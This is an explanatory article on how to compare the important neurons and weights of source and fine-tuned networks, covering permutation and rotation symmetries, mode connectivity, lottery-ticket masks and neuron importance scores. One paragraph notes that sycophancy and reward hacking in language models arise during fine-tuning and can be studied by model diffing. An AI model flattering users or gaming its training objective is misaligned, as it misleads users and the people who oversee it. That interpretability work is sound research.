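# Comparing the important neurons and weights of networks trained on different domains

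## Source networks, target networks and the parts that are compared

Neural networks trained on different kinds of data can rely on some of the same internal parts. To find out whether two networks do, researchers identify the parts that matter most in each and check which parts appear in both.

Office-31, a much-used collection of object pictures, offers a concrete case. It covers 31 categories of object, among them calculators, phones and filing cabinets, and its makers' page, *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, lists three origins for the pictures: the web, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Ma, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes*, trained an image classifier on 2,817 product photographs from Amazon and then adapted a copy of it to 795 webcam pictures of the same categories. The original classifier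 got about 80 percent of held-out Amazon photographs right, but only about 40 percent of the webcam pictures. The adapted copy did far better on webcam pictures and slightly worse on Amazon's. (Some of this may be noise in the labels, since *Adaptiope* (2021) documents annotation errors in Office-31.)

The classifier trained on shop photographs is the source network, and the one adapted to webcam pictures is the target network. Their accuracies do not show how adaptation changed the network internally. For example, the target network might recognise a bicycle with the wheel and handlebar detectors it inherited, or training might have replaced them.

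### Layers, neurons and links

A network processes its input in a sequence of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the incoming activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is a constant, and f is a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights and b, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Each weight connects an earlier neuron to a later one. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

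Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same small filter at every position of the image and produces a grid of activations called a channel. Analysts normally count a channel as one neuron, so they have to reduce its grid to one number per image, for example by taking the largest value. A link between two channels is a small block of weights, one for each relative position. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a link in InceptionV1 where 25 weights in a 5-by-5 block connect an early curve detector to a later, more sophisticated one. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. This link is partly the analysts' construction, because they obtained the 25 weights by multiplying two successive convolutions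 together and leaving out the ReLU between them.

Links far outnumber neurons. The classifier that Ma and colleagues used has 96 channels in its first convolutional layer and 128 in its second, which makes 12,288 possible links between them. Its third and fourth layers have 384 and 256 channels, with 98,304 possible links between them. Nobody can inspect all these links, which is one reason to rank them first. A circuit is a subset of neurons and links that together carry out a particular job.

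Most language models use a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes these lists as a shared channel, the residual stream. A transformer has two kinds of component, and every component reads from the stream and adds its result back to it.

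An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value for each position. For each query, it scores how well the query fits each key, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the mixture by another block of learned weights and adds the result to the residual stream. With four blocks of weights of its own, a head is much larger than a neuron, but many comparisons of language models treat it as one unit.

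The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. In its standard form, it contains a wide row of neurons of the kind defined above. Each MLP neuron has reading weights, which determine its activation from the residual stream, and writing weights, which determine what it adds to the stream when active. No stored weight connects an MLP neuron in one layer to an MLP neuron in a later layer, because everything passes through the stream. An analyst can compute the direct link between them by multiplying the earlier neuron's writing weights by the later neuron's reading weights, entry by entry, and summing the products. This leaves out any influence the earlier neuron has on the later one through heads or MLPs in between.

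### Domains and tasks

Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning* gives the definitions that most of the field follows. A domain is a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution over them, which describes how often each input occurs. A task is a set of labels together with the rule that assigns them to inputs. The network has to learn this rule from examples. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) instead counts the labels as part of the domain.

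Street-view house numbers and handwritten digits share the labels 0 to 9 and differ only in their inputs. The house numbers are colour photographs, often blurred, while the handwritten digits are crisp greyscale strokes. Ma and colleagues give a similar example from text. A classifier trained on political news to tell positive articles from negative ones may misclassify sports news, where writers use different words to praise and complain.

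In other cases the labels differ too. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took a network trained to name the objects in everyday photographs and trained it further to find diseases in chest X-rays. The last layer of a classifier has an output for each label, and "bicycle" has no counterpart among lung diseases, so the analyst can only compare the layers before it. A neuron is important for a particular output, so when the two networks have no output in common, the analyst also has to choose which output to use in each.

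### Three training histories

How the two networks came to be matters at least as much as what they learned from. Three histories cover most cases:

- The target network starts as a copy of the source network, and training continues on the new domain. This is fine-tuning.
- Both networks start as copies of a common ancestor, and each goes through fine-tuning on its own domain.
- Both networks start from random weights and train independently.

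Fine-tuning is popular because it works with little data. In a small demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned the target task from only 30 images. Training from random weights gave an average accuracy of 63.6 percent over eight runs. Freezing every layer of an already trained network and training only a new final classifier gave 69.5 percent, and fine-tuning the whole network gave 76.7 percent. The fine-tuning used steps about 30 times smaller for the inherited layers than for the new classifier, because large updates from 30 images would have overwritten what those layers already encoded. Small steps also tend to keep each neuron close to what it was. With frozen layers, comparing neurons is trivial because the neurons are identical and only their use can differ.

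Neyshabur and colleagues measured how much training history matters by comparing layers in networks of one design (ResNet-50), with chest X-rays as the target domain. They used centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 of how similarly two layers respond to the same inputs.

| Pair of networks | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network and its source | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
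| Two networks fine-tuned from one ancestor | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Two networks trained from random starts | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The gap between the bottom row and the others is very large in the early layers. By the last block, however, the fine-tuned network resembles its source hardly more than two unrelated networks resemble each other, so starting from the source's weights does little to keep a network's late layers similar to it. The two networks with a common ancestor both learned from the same X-rays, and they would presumably be less similar if they had been trained on different domains. Scores of this type also deserve some caution, because Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found conclusions drawn from them to be fragile.

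Neyshabur and colleagues blended the weights of two networks in varying proportions and tested each blend. When the two networks had been fine-tuned from a common ancestor, every blend performed well. When they had been trained from random weights, performance collapsed at intermediate blends, even if both had started from the *same* random weights. Evidently a shared starting point is not enough, and the ancestor must already have learned something. Experiments by Frankle and colleagues, summarised by Barez and colleagues, are consistent with this. Copies of a network that are separated early in training may end up with no straight path of good networks between their weights, while copies separated later tend to stay connected by such a path. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to combine several networks into one, calls a shared trained ancestor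 the most important factor in keeping language models connected in this way. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) likewise notes that methods for merging networks fine-tuned from one base are mostly not meant for networks trained independently.

Networks trained independently can still have parts in common. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four different image classifiers, and saw that a couple of such simple features also form in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 vision models and found a set of interpretable dimensions that recur across them. Its method does not match individual neurons, because these have no fixed correspondence from one model to another.

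### The steps of a comparison

Published comparisons differ a great deal in detail, and many leave out one or more of these steps. A full one goes as follows:

1. Score importance. Run a common set of inputs, the probe inputs, through both networks, give each neuron and link a number for how much it contributes to the output, and keep the k highest (the top-k set).
2. Match neurons. Decide which neuron of the target network corresponds to which neuron of the source network.
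3. Compare links. For each important link in one network, look up the link between the matching neurons in the other and see whether it is important there too.
4. Check against chance. Work out how much overlap luck alone would produce, and run the same comparison on two networks trained on one domain from different random starts, as a yardstick.
5. Test by intervention. Remove or neutralise the parts that seem to be shared, and see whether the outputs of both networks change as expected.

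An analyst needs to score both networks on the same probe inputs. If the source network is scored on shop photographs and the target network on webcam pictures, a difference between the top-k sets could come from the networks or from the pictures. Errors in matching neurons also compound when links are compared. A link has a neuron at each end, so if 70 percent of the neuron matches are right and the errors are independent, only about half of the links have both ends matched correctly.

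### What people want from the answer

One use of these comparisons is to diagnose failed transfer. Training on a source domain can make a network worse at the target task, which Pan and Yang call negative transfer, and accuracy alone does not show why. Accuracy can also mislead when transfer succeeds. Neyshabur and colleagues scrambled the target images, down to single pixels, so that no visual feature learned earlier could help. Networks that started from trained weights still learned much faster than networks that started from random weights. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something simpler than shared feature detectors, such as weights already suited to the general range of pixel values.

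Finding that two domains share important neurons is not enough to tell whether training on one helps or harms the other. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) examines language models trained by reinforcement learning on several domains. It identifies the 10 percent of neurons that each domain changed most, then looks at the ones that two domains have in common. Training on code helped with mathematics, and the two domains had changed their shared neurons in broadly the same direction. Overlap alone did not distinguish this pair from the harmful pair, mathematics and question answering, which changed their shared neurons in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21.

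Engineers also want to know which parts of a trained network to keep. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) bases the choice on how neurons are connected. In a convolutional network, an engineer can freeze a group of valuable neurons and cut the connections into it from neurons still in training. The frozen neurons then keep computing what they did before, and new neurons can build on them. This doesn't work in a transformer, because the residual stream still carries changes from elsewhere into a frozen neuron. The paper therefore uses a different importance score for each design. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) tries to predict the outcome of fine-tuning in advance. It estimates which internal features of a language model fine-tuning will shift, and how strongly those features relate to other domains. The resulting score correlated above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance.

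Safety researchers, by contrast, look for what the two networks do not share. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviors of language models arise during fine-tuning, including sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on the training objective without doing what its designers intended). Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which they call model diffing, may reveal the features or circuits behind such a behavior before anyone deploys the model. A missed match is a serious error here, because it makes a slightly altered old feature look new. They advise treating any feature that seems to exist in only one model as a hypothesis until further tests support it.

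## Why the same index can mean different neurons in two networks

A neuron's index is its position in the stored list of neurons for its layer. One way to compare two networks is to match neurons by index, comparing neuron 17 in one with neuron 17 in the other, and to measure the overlap between two top-k sets by counting the indices they share. This works for many fine-tuned networks, but it is meaningless for networks trained independently, because each network's random initialization determines which neuron ends up with which index.

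### Reordering the neurons of a layer

Take a network with one hidden layer and, for brevity, no constants b:

f(x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and the corresponding column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. The function η applies the nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which changes the order of a list of numbers and does nothing else. Replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, give the short proof that the function stays the same:

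W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP η(W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

The first step holds because η applies the same function to each neuron, so reordering the neurons before or after η gives the same result. The second holds because Pᵀ undoes P. This property is called permutation symmetry, and it also applies to the channels of a convolutional network.

Here is an example with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. The last two columns give each neuron's activation and its contribution to the output for the input x = (3, 2).

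| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, neuron 1 | 2, −1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Network A, neuron 2 | −1, 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Network B, neuron 1 | −1, 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Network B, neuron 2 | 2, −1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |

Both networks output 17 for this input and agree on every other input, but no weight in A equals the weight in the same position in B. Neuron 1 raises the output in A and lowers it in B. If an analyst keeps only the most important neuron of each network, the top-k sets are {1} and {2}, and their Jaccard overlap is 0, even though both networks compute the same function with the same neurons in a different order.

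A layer with m neurons has m! possible orders, which is about 10¹⁵⁰ for 96 channels. Each hidden layer of a deep network can be reordered independently. Reordering a layer moves the rows of its own weight matrix and the columns of the next one, so a weight between two hidden layers can change both its row and column index. Only the network's inputs and outputs keep the same indices, because each pixel has a fixed position and each output has a fixed label.

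*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains why training does not favour one order of neurons over another. Standard random starting weights make every order equally likely, and the usual training methods treat all neurons in a layer by the same rule. If someone shuffled the neurons before training and changed nothing else, training would produce the same final network, shuffled in the same way. A method that set each neuron's learning rate according to its index would be an exception. Otherwise, the correct pairing of neurons between two independent networks is effectively random with respect to index. A random reordering leaves an average of one neuron in its place, however large the layer.

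Permutation symmetry invalidates every comparison that matches neurons or weights by index, including distances between weight matrices, overlaps between top-k sets and lookups of individual connections. It doesn't affect scores that compare whole layers, such as centred kernel alignment.

### Rescaling and splitting neurons

ReLU layers also allow rescaling. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. With c = 10, neuron 1 of network A gets incoming weights of 20 and −10 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Its activation rises from 4 to 40, but its contribution stays at 20.

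Rescaling makes comparisons of raw weight size and raw activation size unreliable, even between correctly paired neurons. It does not affect an importance score based on the product of activation and outgoing weight, or the correlation between two neurons' activations over many inputs. Many training setups include weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which discourages lopsided scalings. In the example, rescaling raises the sum of the squares from 30 to about 500.

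The gated MLPs of many recent language models have a similar freedom. Each neuron has two sets of reading weights. It applies a nonlinearity to the result from the first set and multiplies that by the result from the second. The engineer can multiply the second set by any nonzero number and divide the writing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. That number can be negative, so even the sign of the neuron's activation is arbitrary.

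A single neuron in one network can also correspond to two neurons in another. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) call this semi-permutation symmetry in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. It follows from the identity ReLU(z) = ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z) for any α between 0 and 1. For example, a wider network could replace neuron 1 of network A with two neurons that have the same incoming weights as neuron 1 and outgoing weights of 2.5 each, so that each contributes 10. Such splits make one-to-one pairing and counts of important neurons unreliable, because a neuron that ranks high in one network may appear in the other as two neurons of middling rank.

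### Rotations and changes inside attention

Theus and colleagues sort the symmetries of transformers into four classes according to what each component does with its input. A nonlinearity such as GELU, which acts on each entry separately, allows only permutations. ReLU and the set of attention heads allow semi-permutations. The residual stream allows orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections), and purely linear steps allow any invertible transformation.

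The freedom to rotate comes from the way components read the stream. Before a component reads the list of numbers at a position, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides the list by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change the length of a list, so the step works the same way on a rotated stream. An engineer can rotate the whole stream if every component's reading and writing weights turn with it. (RMSNorm also has learned scale factors, which first have to move into the weights of the next component. The older LayerNorm can be rewritten as RMSNorm in a similar way.)

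Suppose an MLP neuron has writing weights (3, 4) and a later neuron has reading weights (2, 1). The direct link between them is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. Rotating the residual stream by 90 degrees changes the weights to (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), but the link is still 4 + 6 = 10. Rotation therefore makes comparisons of individual stream coordinates, or of individual reading or writing weights, unreliable. It does not change the neurons' activations or the direct links between them, so for language models these links are better to compare than the stored weights.

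Inside an attention head the freedom is larger still. Let x and y be the lists, written as rows, at two positions in the stream. The head's score for the pair depends on

xW_Q(yW_K)ᵀ = xW_QW_Kᵀyᵀ

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights. For any invertible matrix A, W_QA can replace W_Q if W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ replaces W_K, because A and A⁻¹ cancel in the product. The value weights and the head's output weights allow the same exchange. Comparing entry 5 of a query in two networks, or one entry of W_Q, therefore has no meaning. What an analyst can compare is the product W_QW_Kᵀ and the product of the value and output weights, after allowing for any rotation of the stream. Models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys leave less freedom, since A then has to be compatible with those rotations. The heads themselves have no fixed order either, because the layer simply adds up their outputs.

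Some large models contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a gate that chooses among them for each token. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, show that reordering the experts together with their gate weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Adding the same amount to every expert's gate score also leaves it unchanged, because only differences between scores matter. So expert 3 in one model may correspond to a different expert in another, and experts need to be matched as neurons do. Raw gate scores are not comparable between models either.

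### Linear mode connectivity

Blending two networks' weights, as Neyshabur and colleagues did, is a common test of whether the networks line up. If θ_A and θ_B stand for all the weights of the two networks and L for the loss, the error measure that training reduces, then the loss barrier is

B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)] }

The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the average of the two networks' losses. When it is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity.

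The two small networks above fail this test. Averaging their weights gives two identical neurons, each with incoming weights of 0.5 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 2. For the input (3, 2), the averaged network outputs 14, while both originals output 17. For (1, 3), it outputs 14 again, while the originals output −8. Swapping the neurons of network B before averaging makes the averaged network's outputs match those of the originals.

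Theus and colleagues used the barrier to measure how much the extra symmetries of transformers matter. They trained pairs of small transformers independently on the same data, then trained an alignment between them to make the blends work well. One version of the alignment could only reorder the coordinates of the residual stream, while the other could rotate them.

| Networks and data | No alignment | Stream reordered | Stream rotated |
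|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 models, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

(CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.) Reordering removes most of the barrier, and rotation removes most or all of the rest. When Theus and colleagues estimated the rotation from the weights alone, its angles were spread almost evenly over the full circle, as one would expect if the two networks' stream coordinates were unrelated.

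However, a low barrier does not prove that indices match. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that very wide networks, trained independently, can be averaged without alignment and still perform well. For a ResNet-20 widened 32 times, averaging the weights of two networks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2.7 percentage points. Averaging still worked after one network's neurons were randomly shuffled. The two sets of weights hardly interfere, and each layer of the averaged network outputs roughly a scaled-down sum of what the two original layers output. The averaged network therefore behaves like an ensemble of the two, which does not require channel 17 in one to correspond to channel 17 in the other.

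### Moving a lottery-ticket mask to a new random start

Lottery ticket experiments show what happens when researchers carry a set of important weights from one network to another by index. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, holds that a large network contains a small subset of weights that can reach about the same accuracy as the full network when trained alone from its original starting values. Researchers usually find this subset by training the network, removing the smallest weights, and repeating the process. The result is a mask, a list of the positions of the weights to keep. A mask at 90 percent sparsity is in effect a top-k set of weights, with weight size as the importance score and k equal to a tenth of all weights.

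Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, trained two networks, A and B, on the same images from different random starts. They then trained B with A's mask, once applying it unchanged, index by index, and once reordering it to match up the neurons of A and B that respond most alike. As a benchmark, they also trained A again with its own mask. In the runs below, the sparsity was 90 percent and the masked training started from weights saved after 25 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

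| Data and network | A with its own mask | B, mask unchanged | B, mask reordered | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20, 16 times wider | 96.2 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 61.3 | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20, 16 times wider | 82.1 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 43% |
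| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 66.4 | 27% |

The unchanged mask does worst in every row. It still works to some extent, because the network can train around badly placed gaps and because the mask still determines how many weights each layer keeps. The reordered mask keeps the same number in each layer, so its advantage must come from which weights it keeps. The advantage grows as fewer weights remain. With the wide ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 at 97 percent sparsity, starting from epoch 100, accuracy was 75.5 percent with the unchanged mask, 79.6 percent with the reordered mask and 81.1 percent with A's own mask.

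Even so, part of the gap remains, especially on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Adnan and colleagues attribute this to errors in pairing the neurons, which they did using only a small part of the ImageNet data. Real differences between A and B could also contribute, and the experiment cannot separate these two causes.

Reordering the mask hardly helped when B started from its random initial weights. At 90 percent sparsity on CIFAR-10, ResNet20 reached 88.6 percent accuracy with the reordered mask and 88.5 percent with the unchanged one. Adnan and colleagues had paired A's neurons with those of the *fully trained* B. Reordering probably helped so little because B no longer developed the same neurons in the same places when it was trained again from the beginning with most of its weights missing.

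### Networks that share a starting point

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on how early in training a neuron's role settles. Its experiments copied a ResNet-20 at various points during training on CIFAR-10 and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then trained on the same images in the same order, on hardware set to give exactly repeatable results, so only the initial change could make them differ. At the start of training, a tiny change to a single weight was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks. Half a percent of the way through, changes of the same size had much less effect. By the halfway point, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the network's starting weights to produce a barrier.

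Reordering the neurons did not lower these barriers, so the two copies had apparently learned different functions, not just the same neurons in a different order. A high barrier between networks with a shared starting point is therefore poor evidence that their indices no longer match. Low barriers are also poor evidence of matching indices when the networks are very wide.

Fine-tuning begins well after this unstable phase and is usually much more stable. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning copies of a ResNet-50 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than fine-tuning from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. When they started from a checkpoint only 0.24 percent of the way through the original training, fine-tuning was about as unstable as training from random weights.

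In language models, more training on the original data does not always lower the barrier between two fine-tuned copies. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps. On two of the five tasks, both about whether one sentence answers or follows from another, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. OLMo, a model with a billion weights, also became less stable in some cases after longer training. In the language models, the distance between two copies' weights had little or no relation to the barrier between them, so an analyst can't tell from a small distance alone that two fine-tuned models still work alike.

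*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) aligns networks that started from different random weights before averaging them. For networks fine-tuned from one base, it works directly with the entry-by-entry difference between each network's weights and the base's, which assumes that each index still refers to the same neuron after fine-tuning.

### Neuron identifiability

Could a network's design give its neurons fixed identities, so that even independent runs agreed on indices? Bürgin and colleagues call a network's neurons identifiable if separate training runs assign the same features to the same neurons. They study layers whose working weights have the form

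W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

W holds the trainable weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. F and D hold fixed numbers that are the same in every run. If some entries of D are zero, for example, each neuron lacks some of its connections, and F can put constant weights in their place. When every neuron lacks a different set of connections, no reordering of the neurons leaves the function unchanged for all possible inputs, so in theory the network has no permutation symmetry.

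Neurons with different connections may still be interchangeable on real data. Bürgin and colleagues therefore look at a neuron's effective function class, the set of functions it can compute on the inputs it actually receives. Real inputs are highly redundant, so a neuron with no connection to a pixel can often reconstruct that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels. It can then compute the same functions as a neuron that has the connection.

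Two neurons with the same effective function class may differ in realization cost, which is the size of the smallest weights that let a neuron compute a given function. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, the data contain two independent signals, a and b, spread over four inputs as (a, εa, b, εb), where ε is between 0 and 1. Neuron 1 connects only to the first and last inputs, and neuron 2 only to the middle two. Both can compute b, but neuron 2 needs a weight of 1, while neuron 1 needs a weight of 1/ε because it receives b only as εb.

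With ε = 0.1, neuron 1 needs a weight of 10 to compute b. Training tends towards small weights, so neuron 2 will usually compute b instead. With ε = 1, the two neurons need equally large weights, so which one computes b is again random, although the wiring has not changed. With ε = 0, neuron 1 cannot compute b.

Experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 agree with this account. When the experimenters only removed different connections from each neuron, blending two independent networks still failed unless they first reordered the neurons, as with ordinary networks. Large fixed weights in F worked for simple networks on the digits and partly worked for ResNets on CIFAR-10. With these weights, pairing neurons by index was nearly as good as the best pairing an algorithm could find.

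The data also mattered. Bürgin and colleagues built artificial data sets with a controlled number of independent dimensions and trained layers of 64 neurons with large fixed weights. Averaging two networks lowered accuracy by 46.4 percentage points with 2 dimensions, 15.7 with 8 and 6.1 with 32. With few dimensions, many neurons' fixed weights have nearly the same effect on the data, so swapping those neurons has little effect. The same design could therefore give neurons stable identities on one domain and not on another.

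The large fixed weights in such designs restrict what a network can learn. Ordinary networks don't have these weights, so an analyst comparing two independent networks should assume that indices carry no information about which neurons correspond.

### How far fine-tuning can go

A fine-tuned network's weights can also be written as a fixed part plus a trainable part, with the source network's weights as F. If fine-tuning moves a neuron's incoming weights by less than half the distance to the nearest other neuron in the source network, its own old position is still the closest one, and matching by weights returns the same index. In network A above, the incoming weights (2, −1) and (−1, 3) are 5 apart, so each neuron can move by up to 2.5 before it could be mistaken for the other. In deeper layers, this criterion also requires that the neurons feeding into the layer have kept their roles.

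The best evidence on real language models comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested whether one model derives from another. In each MLP layer, they paired the neurons of two models by the similarity of their reading weights and measured how well the paired indices agreed. They repeated the test using activations instead of weights. In all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B design, the indices agreed so strongly that the probability of such agreement between independent models was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of these models was Llemma, which is Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in Llama 2's own training.

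Independent models showed no such agreement. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data, but with different random starts and data orders. The indices agreed no better than chance at every checkpoint up to 18 billion tokens. Training on the same data evidently does not make indices match, though models with a common ancestor can keep matching indices through much further training.

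This test shows that indices agree overall, but it is weak evidence about any particular neuron. An MLP layer in these models has 11,008 neurons, so a rank correlation of only 0.1 in each of the 32 layers would give a combined probability too small for the computer to represent. A substantial minority of neurons could therefore match best with a different index, as a few do in the AlexNet comparison described below.

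A neuron can also keep its index but respond to different features after fine-tuning, as the last block of Neyshabur and colleagues' chest X-ray network suggests. Each neuron there still descended from the source neuron with the same index, but you could no longer tell much about what it responded to from what the source neuron had responded to. Comparing by index is still the right way to find out what happened to a given neuron, but it is a bad way to find where the target network now detects a particular feature, such as wheels.

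None of these studies gives a number of training steps or tokens after which an index stops referring to the same neuron in both networks, and that number probably differs between layers. Researchers can check by running a matching algorithm on each layer and counting how many neurons it pairs with the same index in the other network. This is worth doing even when the networks' ancestry is known, because developers sometimes rearrange a network before training it further. For example, Llama 3.2-3B started from a pruned copy of Llama 3.1-8B, and removing neurons from a layer renumbers the ones that remain.

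## Scoring how important a neuron or weight is

An analyst has to define importance before checking whether two networks share their important neurons. Some scores measure how active a neuron is, some measure how strongly the output responds to it, and some combine the two. Within the same network, the neurons that rank as important can be very different depending on the score used.

In the formulas below, F(x) is the output of interest for an input x, such as a classifier's score for "bicycle" before it turns its scores into probabilities. yⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j. Several importance scores also need a baseline input x′ that carries as little information as possible, such as a black image.

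### Scores for neurons

The simplest score is mean activation over n probe inputs:

Aⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ yⱼ(xᵢ)

Scoring a neuron by its activation takes one run of the network per input and needs neither labels nor gradients, but it ignores what later layers do with the activation. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so the score can't distinguish neurons that raise the output from neurons that lower it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight scores for finding groups of neurons that drive a model's predictions, using a million prompts. The three scores that don't use gradients did far worse than all five that do, and slightly worse than a control with shuffled neurons.

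The ablation effect is the change in output when the analyst replaces a neuron's activation with some value r:

Δⱼ = F(x) − F(x, with yⱼ set to r)

Common choices for r are zero, the neuron's average activation, and its activation on a different input (activation patching). For language models, *NEAT* (2025) lists a version in which F is the log-probability of the model's top predicted word. Ablation needs a separate run for every neuron and input, which takes a lot of compute in a large network. It also misses redundancy, because removing one of two neurons with the same function may change nothing. Setting a neuron to zero can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the measured effect has little to do with the neuron's normal role.

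Gradient times activation is much cheaper:

yⱼ · ∂F/∂yⱼ

Computing this score for every neuron takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The score assumes that the output would keep changing at its current rate as the neuron's activation falls to zero, which is often false in a nonlinear network.

Integrated gradients average the gradient over a path from the baseline to the input instead of using its value at the input alone. The original method scores input features such as pixels:

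IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the black image gradually turns into the photograph. To score a hidden neuron, many methods put the neuron's change in activation in place of the pixel's change in brightness:

Gⱼ = (yⱼ(x) − yⱼ(x′)) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂yⱼ dα

This gives every part of the path equal weight, even though the neuron's activation may stay constant for half of the path and change quickly in the rest. Conductance weights each part by how much the activation changes there.

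### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined conductance as the flow of integrated gradients through a neuron. Its derivation needs only the chain rule. As the input moves along the straight path from x′ to x, every neuron in a layer changes, and the output changes with them:

dF/dα = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(dyⱼ/dα)

Neuron j's share of this change, added up over the whole path, is its conductance:

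Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(dyⱼ/dα) dα

Adding the conductances of all neurons in the layer gives the integral of dF/dα, so

Σⱼ Cⱼ = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness means that a layer's scores add up exactly to the change in output from the baseline. It holds only if every route from input to output passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each MLP, so the neurons of one MLP account for only part of the change.

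The original formula had an extra sum over all input features, which made it slow to compute. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that this sum simplifies to dyⱼ/dα, as in the formula above. In practice, an analyst divides the path into perhaps 10 to 100 steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the neuron's change in activation over that step, and adds up the products.

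A single ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 2, an outgoing weight of 3 and an input of 1 has an activation of 2 and produces an output of 6. Along the path from a baseline of 0, the activation is 2α, which grows at a rate of 2, and the gradient of the output with respect to the activation is always 3. The conductance is therefore 2 · 3 = 6, which is the whole output, as completeness requires.

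Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. The activation becomes 20, but the conductance stays at 20 · 0.3 = 6. The table shows four more small networks in which the scores disagree. The baseline is always x = 0, and ablation sets the neuron to zero.

| Neuron and output | Input x | Activation | Ablation effect | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
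|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = ReLU(2x), F = 3y | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| y = ReLU(20x), F = 0.3y | 1 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| y = 2x, F = min(y, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
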